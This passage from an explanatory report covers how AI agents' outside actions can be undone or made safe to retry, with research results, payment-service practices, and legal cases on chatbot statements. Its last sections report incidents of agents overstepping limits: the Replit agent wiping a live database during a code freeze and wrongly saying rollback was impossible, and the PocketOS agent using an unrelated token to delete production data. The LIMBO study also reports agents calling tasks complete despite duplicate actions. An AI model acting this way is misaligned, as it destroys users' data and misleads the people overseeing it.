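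Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, mostly avoid the need for compensation. Their data-analysis agent works in cycles of exploring, running code and checking the result. If the check succeeds, the system keeps the changes; otherwise, it discards them and tries again. For actions with outside effects, Sun and colleagues envision "skills", reusable packages of tools and instructions, with rollback and compensation built in. Their system performed 10.6% better than leading agents, including Claude Code, on data-analysis tasks, but failed attempts at these tasks can be discarded, so the result does not show that the approach can reverse a payment.

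### Actions that nobody can fully undo

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) divides actions into compensable, partially compensable and non-compensable. For the refund agent, marking a record as pending is compensable. Paying the wrong person is partially compensable, since the company may recover the money but not the time and goodwill. Sending an email is non-compensable. Tallam proposes that a company classify actions when it writes the agent's rules and require explicit permission for any that are non-compensable.

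Tallam also treats permission to act as permission to compensate if the conditions for the action no longer hold. This is reasonable for releasing a hotel room but much less so for reclaiming refunds, because a manager who authorises an agent to pay 200 people has not obviously authorised it to charge 120 of them. Once a stop has disabled the agent's payment key, reclaiming money would also need a separate credential, as releasing the lock does, and preferably separate approval.

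*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks, before an agent acts, whether the action can be undone. It scores each action from 0 (irreversible) to 1 (fully reversible), using human-written rules for each tool. A costly reversal lowers the score, and a sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step. The system blocks anything below 0.80. If a hotel kept 30% of the price on cancellation and the rules reduced the score by the same proportion, the booking would score 0.70 and the system would block it.

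This check improved the performance of four of the six models on airline tasks. But it helped in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type, and the stronger models often did worse with it. One likely reason is that an irreversible action can be exactly what the customer asked for. For example, if the rules classed payments as irreversible, the check would stop the refund agent before it paid its first refund.

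There is little research on undoing agents' actions. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works and found 27 with some form of rollback. That count combines three abilities: restoring the agent's own stored information, compensating for a partly completed task, and reversing an effect on the outside world. They consider 27 almost certainly too high a count for the last ability, which is the one that matters for payments. They also note that common benchmarks test whether an agent's action was correct but not whether anyone could trace and reverse a wrong one. The survey may miss relevant work on agents without lasting memory.

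### When the compensation fails

A compensation is another action on an outside service, so it can fail like the original. Suppose the company did have to reclaim the 120 refunds, and each attempt independently had a 98% chance of working. The chance that all 120 would work the first time is 0.98^120, or about 9%. On average, about 2.4 would fail.

Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* recommends recording the progress of a rollback so that it can resume after a failure. Each compensating step should be safe to repeat. Retrying helps with temporary faults, but it won't recover money from a closed account. Once retries run out, the system should set the failed step aside and alert a person with details of what went wrong.

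It should also continue with any compensations that don't depend on the failed one. RAC's published rollback procedure ends with an error at the first compensation that fails. If that happened on the tenth of 120 reclaims, the company would not reclaim the money from the remaining 110 customers, and the rollback would also be half-finished.

The order of compensations can matter too. Sagas conventionally undo steps in reverse order, but Microsoft advises starting with the system most sensitive to inconsistent data. For instance, if another program uses the refund totals to calculate and pay staff bonuses every hour, correcting those totals may be more urgent than contacting customers.

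### When others have already acted on the result

The steps of a saga take effect one at a time, so other people and programs can see and use the results before the saga has finished. Restoring the old data would then erase any changes they had made. Suppose the refunds were store credit and a customer had $100 before receiving the $40. They then spend $60, which leaves $80. Restoring the saved balance of $100 would also undo the $60 charge, while subtracting $40 gives the correct balance of $40. A compensation should therefore offset only the agent's own change.

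Even a correct compensation may cause trouble. If the customer had spent $130, subtracting the refund would leave a balance of minus $30. The company would have to demand money from someone who had done nothing wrong, or accept the loss.

One precaution is to mark results as provisional. Microsoft describes a "semantic lock", a label that shows other programs that an update is still in progress. The database could show a refund as "pending" until the agent had confirmed it, and the accounting program could leave pending refunds out of its reports. This works only for programs that check the label. Mohammadi and colleagues concede a similar limit for Atomix, which can make other agents under its control wait but can't stop anyone outside from seeing a booking as soon as the agent makes it.

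The longer a failed job sits unattended, the more people will have relied on the steps it completed. A hotel may have turned away other guests, or a customer may have used a refund to pay a bill. Microsoft recommends pausing for human review when the consequences are serious or unclear. Its example is a traveller whose flights are booked but whose hotel is full. An automatic rollback would cancel the flights, but the traveller might prefer a different hotel, so the system should ask before cancelling anything.

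## Actions whose outcome is unknown

A company can finish or compensate for a payment only if it knows whether the payment took place. For refund 121, it doesn't know, because the call timed out. That leaves three possibilities:

- The processor never carried out the request, perhaps because it never arrived.
- The processor made the refund, but the confirmation was lost on the way back.
- The request is still on its way, and the processor will make the refund later.

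All three look the same to the harness. A timeout therefore differs from an explicit refusal, such as an error for an invalid account number. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, requires programs to treat the two differently because a timeout "only means that the result is unknown".

### Retrying, stopping and checking

Both of the obvious responses to a timeout can go wrong:

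| What happened to the original request | Retry without a key | Do nothing | Retry with the same idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never carried out | Paid once | Not paid | Paid once |
| Carried out, reply lost | Paid twice | Paid once | Paid once |
| Still on its way | Paid twice | Paid once, late | Paid once |

Many methods for improving agents have the model reconsider after an error and try again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) points out that this helps when the model chose the wrong tool or the wrong inputs. But if a payment succeeded and only the reply was lost, a retry repeats the payment.

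Whether a retried refund pays the customer twice can depend on the size of the original purchase. Stripe, a large payment processor, lets a company issue several partial refunds on a charge, up to the full amount. If customer 121 had paid $40, Stripe would reject a second $40 refund. If they had paid $100, Stripe would accept a second $40 refund and reject a third.

Doing nothing avoids a double payment, but the company may still owe the customer $40. The natural compromise is to look up the customer's refunds and retry only if there is none. This can also fail:

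1. At 14:00:00 the harness sends the refund request, which gets stuck in a queue.
2. At 14:00:30 the harness stops waiting.
3. At 14:00:35 it looks up customer 121 and finds no refund.
4. At 14:00:40 it sends a new request, and the processor pays $40.
5. At 14:01:30 the original request leaves the queue, and the processor pays another $40.

The query at 14:00:35 was accurate, but it could not reveal a payment that had not happened yet. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that no amount of checking solves this by itself. Suppose an agent always completes the refund within a time T, even if the original request is lost. To do so, it must resend a lost request within T. Now suppose the original request is instead delayed by more than T plus the time a new payment takes to appear in the records. Until it retries, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request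 had been lost, so it resends the request and the customer is paid twice.

The proof does not apply if the delay has a known upper limit. For example, suppose the processor guarantees to carry out or drop every request within two minutes, and new refunds always appear in its records within one minute. If the harness waits three minutes after sending the request and finds no refund, it can safely retry. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

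### Idempotency keys

A retry is harmless if the harness sends it with the same idempotency key as the original request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the processor saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for any repeats. If the retry arrives first, the processor pays on the retry and treats the original as the repeat. It also rejects a repeat if details such as the amount have changed.

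The key has to be on the original request. If the harness sent refund 121 without a key, adding one to the retry does not help, because the processor cannot match the retry to the earlier request.

Keys can be random or based on something the company already records, such as an order number. If a key were based only on the customer's number and the company owed that customer another $40 the same day, Stripe would treat the second refund as a repeat and not pay it. A key that identifies both the refund job and the customer avoids this.

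Keys also expire. Nuvei's *idempotency support* sets a limit of 15 minutes, after which the payment company treats a request with the same key as a new operation. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* guarantees at least 24 hours for the older version of its interface and gives 30 days for the newer one. If the refund agent fails on a Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, retrying with the same key on Monday could pay the refund twice.

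For the older version, Stripe advises against using either the old key or a new one after 24 hours. The company should instead look up the refund, inspect the original request in its account and check Stripe's change notifications. If the outcome is still unclear, it should contact Stripe before repeating the payment. Because a stopped task can become harder to resolve the longer it waits, the harness should record when each key expires.

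Even with a valid key, if Stripe returns a general server error (code 500), the payment may or may not have gone through. Stripe saves that error and returns it again for the same key, so a retry provides no new information and the company has to investigate. But if Stripe reports that a request with the same key is still running, the harness should wait and try again with that key.

Stripe's libraries can create idempotency keys and retry requests automatically, but a program that retries after a restart has to save the key itself. Before sending a request, an agent's harness should therefore create the key and save it in storage that survives a restart.

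Some services offer another safeguard. Wix's *About Preventing Unintended Refunds* describes an optional field where a program enters how much of a charge the company has already refunded. Wix rejects the refund if the amount is wrong. If the original request and the retry both contain $0, Wix pays whichever arrives first and rejects the other. Wix says programs can omit the field if they look up the current total immediately beforehand. Omitting it would be unsafe for refund 121, because the lookup would miss a request still on its way.

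### Queries that can settle the matter

A query settles the outcome only if it shows what happened to the request itself. *RetryBench* (2026), a test of how models handle retries, notes that an empty result can mean that the action failed, is still pending or has finished but is not yet visible. Retrying a payment without an idempotency key is safe only if an authoritative source confirms that the original request has not produced a payment and will not produce one later.

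*OpenAgenet* recommends using the original request's identifier to check its status before submitting anything again. "Request 121 was rejected and will not run" would be a more useful answer than "Customer 121 has no refunds", which doesn't rule out that the request might still run.

Positive answers can be ambiguous too, because a service may confirm only that it has received a request. If the processor replied "accepted" to the request for refund 121, the company would not know whether the customer had the money. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), a proposal for transactions between agents, argues that outside systems should confirm when an effect is permanent and visible.

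### Writing the action to the log first

None of this is possible if the harness crashes and leaves no record of the request. Databases deal with a similar problem through write-ahead logging, which *LogAct* (2026) describes as logging a description of each transaction before changing any data. After a crash, the database can redo or undo the work from this log. *LogAct* points out that this does not carry over directly to agents, because their actions can be almost anything and often have no defined way to redo or undo them.

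A log can still show which actions may have happened. Zhang distinguishes three situations after a crash:

- There is no entry for the action, so the harness never sent it.
- There is an entry, and the harness can establish that it had not begun sending. It can cancel the entry.
- There is an entry, and sending may have begun. The outcome is unknown.

In Zhang's design, a timeout or a crashed process never counts as evidence that nothing happened. If the harness wrote its entries only after receiving a reply, refund 121 would be missing from the log and look the same as the 79 refunds the agent never started.

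Joshi says that after a crash, the harness should report each unresolved call to the model as "outcome unknown, check before repeating" instead of "failed". A stricter option is to refuse new messages until a person has resolved the call.

After a crash, Joshi's harness also marks calls as unknown if they never started, which creates unnecessary checks but does not cause duplicate payments. More seriously, the harness does not force each log entry onto the disk, so the log survives a program crash but may not survive a power cut. Forcing each entry onto the disk is slower, but the delay would hardly matter for 200 payments.

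Even a perfect log cannot show what happened at an outside service such as a payment processor. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that records every action before it happens, but states that acting and recording the result are still separate operations. If a crash occurs between them, the outside service has to help determine the call's outcome.

| Precaution | What the harness can do alone | What the outside service must offer |
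|---|---|---|
| Log | Record each call before sending it and mark unresolved calls as unknown | Nothing |
| Idempotency key | Create one key per refund, save it and reuse it | Recognise repeats and keep keys for long enough |
| Status query | Save the request's identifier | Report whether the request has finished, failed for good or may still run |
| Waiting | Record when it sent the request | Publish an upper limit on delays and keep to it |

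If the service offers nothing in the right-hand column, the harness can avoid making matters worse by not retrying, but it may have to leave the refund unresolved and alert someone.

### How often agents duplicate actions

Li measured how well agents handle these situations with LIMBO, a test environment of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The agents performed tasks such as charging customers for an invoice or announcing a software release. In each faulty run, LIMBO introduced one of twelve faults and compared the agent's actions with a hidden record of what had taken effect. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine models and four harnesses, three of them commercially or publicly available and one minimal.

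The task instructions told agents to perform every action exactly once. The six strongest models usually managed this when an immediate check could reveal what had happened, but not otherwise:

| Fault | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Action completed, reply lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| Action completed, server reported an error | Error 500 | 8% |
| Request still on its way | Timeout | 56% |
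| Network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

When the request was still on its way, the rate ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still produced a duplicate. Almost all of them waited for the service's stated delay in updating its records, which is unrelated to how long a request may take to arrive. When the network delivered a request twice, the rates were almost identical across models because nothing indicated a problem.

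Being able to check an action's outcome sometimes made agents less careful. Among actions that were unsafe to repeat, they duplicated 28% to 31% of those whose outcome they could look up, but only 13% of those whose outcome they could not. When they couldn't look it up, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes. A company can't expect that much from its staff.

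A safety feature in the harness, described as checking before any identical retry, had a similar effect on GPT-6 Sol. With it, the model requested human help less often, and its duplicate rate for delayed requests rose from 50% to 71%.

Idempotency keys worked much better. When Li changed the services to accept a key for every action that was unsafe to repeat, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without help from the harness. For delayed requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when agents sent the original request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness can prevent both mistakes by managing the keys itself.

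Li also tested how long a harness would have to wait without keys. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait succeeded in only 84%, and the average run took about 50 minutes. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded in an average of 1.5 minutes.

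Some software automatically repeats a failed request before the model sees the error. Without keys, these retries reduced the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%.

The duplicates would have been hard to find from the agents' reports. In the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

These percentages apply to runs with deliberate faults, so they do not show how often agents duplicate payments in ordinary use. The services were also simulated. LIMBO's refund tool allowed only full refunds and rejected repeats, so the study did not test a partial refund like the one that could pay customer 121 twice. But Li's proof also supports the result for delayed requests, and it applies to any service without keys or a known limit on delays.

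### Planning with several possible states

If a service has only some of these safeguards, an agent has to choose between checking, waiting, retrying and asking for help. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, describe a system that makes this choice by keeping track of everything that might have happened:

1. It starts with a list of possible states. For refund 121, these would be "not carried out", "paid" and "still on its way".
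2. After each new observation, it removes the states that the observation rules out.
3. It checks each proposed action against every remaining state. If a retry would pay twice in any of them, the system blocks it, however unlikely that state is.
4. A planner compares the permitted actions, looking up to six decisions ahead, and chooses the one most likely to lead to a confirmed, safe completion.
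5. The system certifies the task as complete only if the goal is met in every remaining state and no pending action could undo it.

Zhu and colleagues first tested the system without language models, on 37 simulated cases. The planner safely completed and certified 28. Three simpler methods, which used fixed rules or looked only one step ahead, also certified 28 each. A fifth method, which stopped immediately, certified two. The other four all used the same safety check, so planning further ahead did not increase the number of completions. Planning further ahead reduced the simulated fees from 192 units with one set of rules to 188, but took about 9.5 seconds of computing time in total instead of 0.14.

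In a separate experiment, two small language models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, certified 30 of 58 completions when given the planner's advice and 9 of 58 when given only the task and the evidence. The same safety check screened every action in both conditions. It rejected 123 unsafe proposals when the models had the advice and 317 when they did not.

The experiment is good evidence that telling these models what to do next helped them. It does not show that they needed a planner, because Zhu and colleagues did not test advice from the simpler rules, which had done equally well in the other test. The cases also came from 19 types of task that the researchers had used while developing the system. Larger models might need less help.

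The main limitation is that the researchers gave the system a complete model of how each service could behave. The model listed every possible starting state and, for each one, the results and delays of all future attempts. Only the actual starting state of each run was hidden. A real payment processor does not provide such a list, and its behaviour may change. The tests also excluded tasks in which several operations change the same record, and batches in which the system cannot tell which items succeeded.

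If an observation contradicts every state on the list, the system stops with an error, but it may not detect that a possibility is missing. If the list for refund 121 omitted "still on its way", a query that found no payment could leave "not carried out" as the only state left on the list. The safety check would then allow a second refund.

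## Pending messages and commitments to other people

The 200 refund emails are still due to go out at 17:00. Unless the company acts before then, 79 or 80 of them will be false, depending on whether customer 121 was paid. Whatever the company does about the emails, it still owes the unpaid customers their money.

### From draft to reliance

What a company can do about a message depends on how far the message has got:

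| Stage | What has happened | What the company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The text exists only in the harness | Change or delete it |
| Queued | The message is waiting to go out | Withdraw it, if the queue or mail provider allows this |
| Sent | The message is on its way or in the customer's mailbox | Send a correction and hope the customer sees it first |
| Read | The customer believes the message | Send a correction before the customer acts |
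| Relied upon | The customer has acted, for example by spending the $40 | Make good any loss, which is a form of compensation |

The step from queued to sent matters most, because the company can't withdraw a sent message on its own. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 1999), which nearly all US states have adopted, treats a message as sent when it leaves the control of the sender and of anyone sending it on the sender's behalf. The refund emails are probably still unsent under that definition while they wait at the mail provider.

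Under the act, a message counts as received when it reaches a system the recipient uses for such messages, even if nobody has noticed it. The act does not address messages that a sender later pulls back from a mailbox, as some office mail systems allow. Its official comments compare pulling a message back to removing a letter from someone's letterbox.

### Outboxes, delays and expiry dates

The refund agent scheduled its emails on the assumption that it would finish paying by 17:00. A common design called the transactional outbox avoids this by tying each message to the event it reports:

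1. The payment processor confirms a refund.
2. In one database transaction, the harness marks the refund as paid and adds the customer's email to a table called the outbox. Either both changes take effect or neither does.
3. A separate program, the relay, reads the outbox, passes each email to the mail provider and marks it as sent.

With this design, the crash would have left 120 emails, all of them true. Customer 121 would have received nothing, because no confirmation had arrived. If the relay crashes after passing on an email but before marking it as sent, it will send the email again when it restarts. A duplicate notice is a small nuisance, and idempotency keys can prevent it if the mail provider supports them.

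Cordon's outbox instead holds every message until the whole task has passed its checks, which suits messages about the task as a whole. Chen and colleagues treat even the agent's final answer to its user as an outward effect. That makes sense here because "all 200 refunds are done" would be as false as the emails.

A delayed send leaves time between deciding to send a message and the message going out. Gmail's "undo send" feature, for example, allows up to 30 seconds. For an agent, the delay has to be longer than the time needed to detect a failure and withdraw the message. If a monitor needs 30 seconds to detect a crash and a clean-up program needs two minutes to reach the mail provider, a five-minute delay is enough. But a delayed message still goes out if nobody intervenes, which is the problem with the refund emails.

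An expiry time reverses that default. Many message queues let the sender set a time after which the queue drops an undelivered message. The refund emails could have expired at 16:55 unless the harness renewed them, like a lease. Expiry can also remove messages that people need, such as a fraud warning, so the queue should report what it drops. Expiry does not work on an email that has already arrived, so a time-limited offer should state its deadline in the text.

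### Holding 200 emails or sending 120

The company could withdraw all 200 emails, or withdraw 80 and send the 120 that are true. One reason to send the 120 is that those customers have their money and may be wondering about it. But nobody yet knows why the agent stopped. If it was working from last year's list, the company may try to reclaim the payments, and the emails will have encouraged people to spend the money.

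Suppose each misleading email costs the company $5 in calls and apologies, and delaying a correct one costs 10 cents. These figures are invented.

| Option | Cost if the list was right | Cost if the list was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send all 200 | $395 or $400 | $1,000 |
| Send only the 120 | $0 | $600 |
| Hold all 200 | About $12 | $0 |

If p is the chance that the list was wrong, the average loss is 12(1 − p) from holding everything and 600p from sending the 120. These are equal when p is about 2%. Just after an unexplained failure, few companies could be 98% sure that the list was right, so it makes sense to hold all 200 and release the 120 once someone has checked. Holding everything is also easier in a hurry, because a mail provider may treat the emails as a single campaign that its customers can only cancel as a whole.

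The answer depends on how urgent the messages are. If each day's delay cost $1 per customer, perhaps because the emails gave a collection time, the break-even chance would rise to about 17%. The email to customer 121 should wait in any case.

### What a crash does to a commitment

Withdrawing the emails does not change what the company owes. Researchers who study systems of several software agents have a precise way of describing such debts. In the 1990s the computer scientist Munindar Singh proposed treating a commitment as a relation with four parts, C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition holds. For customer 130, it might be:

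C(company, customer 130, customer returns the goods, company pays $40)

Once the customer has returned the goods, the company owes the $40 unconditionally. A few operations can then end the commitment or transfer it:

| Operation | Who performs it | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | Debtor | The company pays the $40 |
| Cancel | Debtor | The company withdraws its promise, which is a breach if the goods are already back |
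| Release | Creditor | The customer gives up the refund |
| Delegate | Debtor | The company has another firm take on the debt |
| Assign | Creditor | The customer transfers the right to the $40 to someone else |

A crash is none of these. Singh argued that researchers should define agents' promises by the interactions between the parties, since outsiders cannot check what an agent believes or intends. On this view, killing the agent or erasing its memory leaves all 79 commitments in place. Later versions of the theory added deadlines. If the company had promised the refunds by Friday and the agent stayed silent past then, all 79 commitments would be broken without anyone deciding to break them.

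An email saying "your refund has been paid" does not discharge the debt. If the refund has not been paid, the email may make the debt harder to notice, because a customer who believes it will stop asking for the money.

The company owes the money, so it remains the debtor even if another agent takes over the rest of the list. If the company delegates the debt itself to another firm that then fails to pay, the outcome depends on the terms of the delegation. In some versions of the theory, the original debtor remains responsible, which is safer for customers.

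A harness could record these commitments in a list outside the agent, with a deadline for each. Ding and colleagues include lists of open commitments in an agent's lasting state, and argue that each outside commitment should be traceable to the internal record that authorised it. Commitments made in free text are hard to list. An agent that writes "someone will call you tomorrow" has made a promise that no payment log contains. Other commitments are easier to list, such as an order resting in a market, which other traders can accept while the agent is down.

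### When an automated promise is binding

The theory describes what happens to a commitment, but not whether a court would enforce it. The US act answers part of that question. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by an individual, and allows such programs to form contracts even if no person knew what the programs were doing. The Massachusetts General Court, for instance, enacted this rule in *Section 14*. In their comments, the commissioners call an electronic agent a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. They also anticipated software that could act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition.

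The act is less helpful when the agent makes a mistake. A person who accidentally orders 1,000 items from a machine instead of 100 can cancel if the machine gave them no chance to correct the error. To cancel, they must report the error promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. A company whose own agent makes the error has no equivalent right and usually has to rely on the general law of mistake.

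Under the Model Law on Automated Contracting from the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL, 2025), an automated action is attributed to whoever uses the system to take it, even if the result is surprising, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. An optional article prevents the other party from relying on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. A promise to refund $40,000 on a $40 purchase would probably fall under this exception, but a promise to refund $45 might not.

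Another article of the Model Law prevents a company from escaping a legal duty merely because it used an automated system, and UNCITRAL's guide extends this to failing to perform a contract. The agent's crash alone would therefore not excuse the company from paying the 79 customers. However, the Model Law has legal force only in countries that enact it, and it leaves liability to other laws. Companies can settle some of these points in their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May.

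The refund emails contain statements of fact rather than promises, so they are closer to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but Air Canada did not accept applications after travel.

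Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an inaccurate statement made without reasonable care, reasonable reliance on the statement and a resulting loss. By the same reasoning, a customer who read the false refund email, spent $40 and incurred a bank charge might be able to recover that charge. The decision does not settle whether a company can exclude this liability in its terms, because Air Canada described its terms but did not submit them.

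A German court reached a similar result in May 2026, in a case brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. A cosmetic treatment company's chatbot had falsely described two of its doctors as specialists in plastic surgery. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could trace why it gave a particular answer. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm still treated the answers as the company's own commercial conduct, partly because the company had later stopped them easily with a new instruction and a word filter, which showed that it had control. The court ordered the company to stop misleading advertising, so the ruling does not decide whether a chatbot's promise creates a contract. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June because the court had allowed an appeal.

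The Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided in favour of a chatbot's provider in December 2025. A user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. It then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue. He did, for 9,999 yuan, and lost. The newspaper 浙江法治报, in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), lists the court's reasons for finding that the promise did not bind the provider:

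- An AI system has no legal personality, so it cannot act as the provider's agent or messenger.
- The provider had not used the model to set or convey its own intentions.
- Social norms and business practice did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The provider had never indicated that it was willing to be bound by the model's output.

The second reason may not help a company that uses an agent to tell customers about its own refunds, since that agent conveys the company's decisions. The court also found that Liang had shown no loss and that the provider had taken reasonable care. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) notes that the full judgment was not public as of February.

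In the United States, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no decided case of this kind as of June. California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable. DLA Piper sees the Canadian and German decisions as a possible move towards strict liability (liability without fault). *Moffatt* only weakly supports this reading, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* suggests another basis for liability, apparent authority, under which a business may be bound by what it led customers to believe its agent could do.

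### Telling the people affected

If the company withdraws the emails, the 79 unpaid customers will hear nothing. That is reasonable if the refunds will resume within an hour and nobody has given the customers a date. Silence becomes harder to justify as a promised date approaches. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds businesses responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns that businesses can mislead customers by what they leave out, and that they should fix problems especially quickly when an agent deals with many people. UNCITRAL mentions malfunctions as something companies might have to disclose, but the Model Law creates no duty to disclose them.

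An automatic notice can reach everyone within minutes. It should come from a separate program, use text that people approved in advance, and contain only what the records support: "Your $40 refund is delayed. You do not need to do anything." Adding "we will write again by Friday" would create 79 new commitments that someone would have to take charge of. Before sending the notices, the company should confirm that the agent has stopped, because a false alarm could produce 79 notices of a delay just before the refunds arrive.

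Personal messages take longer. At ten minutes each, writing to 79 people would take about 13 hours, which is hard to justify for a routine delay. An employee's time is better spent on customer 121, explaining that the company is checking the payment and asking whether the money has arrived. The answer could settle the matter only if it is yes.

If the false emails have already gone out, the company should send an automatic correction at once, because more customers will act on the original every hour. It should state in the subject line that the refund has not been paid, since an unopened correction may legally count as received but will not stop a customer from spending the money. The correction should also include a way to reach an employee authorized to reimburse bank charges.

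## Agents that try to repair their own errors

An employee or a separate clean-up program can do everything described so far, from releasing the lock to correcting the emails. The refund agent could also do it, just as a Level 4 car performs its own fallback. But engineers design and test the car's fallback manoeuvre in advance, whereas an agent usually improvises its repairs.

### Arguments for and against self-repair

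The agent already has the history of the task, including its instructions and the result of nearly every call, which an engineer would have to piece together from logs. It is also running and logged in, so it can act within seconds, which helps if false emails are due to go out in ten minutes and the engineer on duty is asleep. Many obstacles are also trivial. If a folder is missing, the agent should probably create it and carry on without waking anyone.

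The main argument against self-repair is that the error behind the failure may also affect the repair. If the refund agent was working from last year's list, it will check its payments against the same list and find nothing wrong. Suppose one task in 20 fails, and one repair in 20 fails independently. Both then fail in one task in 400. If half of the task failures instead come from a misunderstanding that also ruins the repair, the figure rises to about one in 38.

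A repair is also a new action, and it may be one that nobody has authorised. A manager who approves 200 refunds has not approved a search for another password if the first one stops working. The login may have failed because of a fault or because a permission rule is working as intended, and the agent may be unable to tell which.

Repairs can fail in the same ways as other actions. Zhu and colleagues point out that the outcome of a compensating action can also be unknown. Perera and colleagues argue that developers can't depend on language models to reverse failed operations, because retries make the model's context more complex and mistakes more likely. People also make things worse under pressure, as engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital did in 2012.

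### The Replit deletion

In the best-known case, in July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze, telling the agent to make no more changes without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then received empty results from database queries and ran commands that wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

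LatestLY identifies the command as "npm run db:push". Such commands change a database to match the structure recorded in the program's code. Prisma, a maker of database tools, warns that they are meant for development and delete any data that no longer fits. The agent's later messages described a "catastrophic failure" and said it had "panicked". Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent had seen an empty database and assumed the command would be safe.

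These explanations are weak evidence of the cause, because a model generates them afterwards and they may be plausible without being accurate. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he then recovered the data himself. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company separated development databases from production (live) ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

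### Amazon's disputed outage

In December 2025, a 13-hour interruption affected a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to track their costs. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, which was based on four people familiar with the matter, engineers had let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". One employee also described a second outage, after engineers let an agent resolve a problem on its own.

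Amazon disputes this. It blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and not AI, in a statement collected by the AI Incident Database. Amazon also says there was only one outage, which affected one of 39 regions, according to TechTarget.

The two accounts of the December outage are partly compatible. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) explains that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected. The agent may have chosen a destructive repair, and a human error may have allowed the repair to go ahead. With narrower permissions, the same request might simply have been refused.

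### The PocketOS deletion

The most fully documented case of 2026 happened on 24 April at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it found that two credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume hosted by the cloud company Railway.

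To delete the volume, the agent took an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the live database, which a single call deleted in nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and listed the safety rules it had broken.

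PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, which left rental firms without records for customers arriving to collect cars. Staff rebuilt bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

Railway's account differs in places. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the company has since recovered all of the data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, but Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable. Crane also complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular uses. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice clear.

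Railway's website already let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. The delay protects customers regardless of why an agent deletes something, as long as someone notices within two days.

A Railway user reported a similar repair in an undated forum post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, though this is one person's account. The user, johanstivenrengifo, says he asked Railway's own agent only to analyse a connection error, but it deleted the database and its disk and set up empty replacements.

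### Improvised repair and plain error

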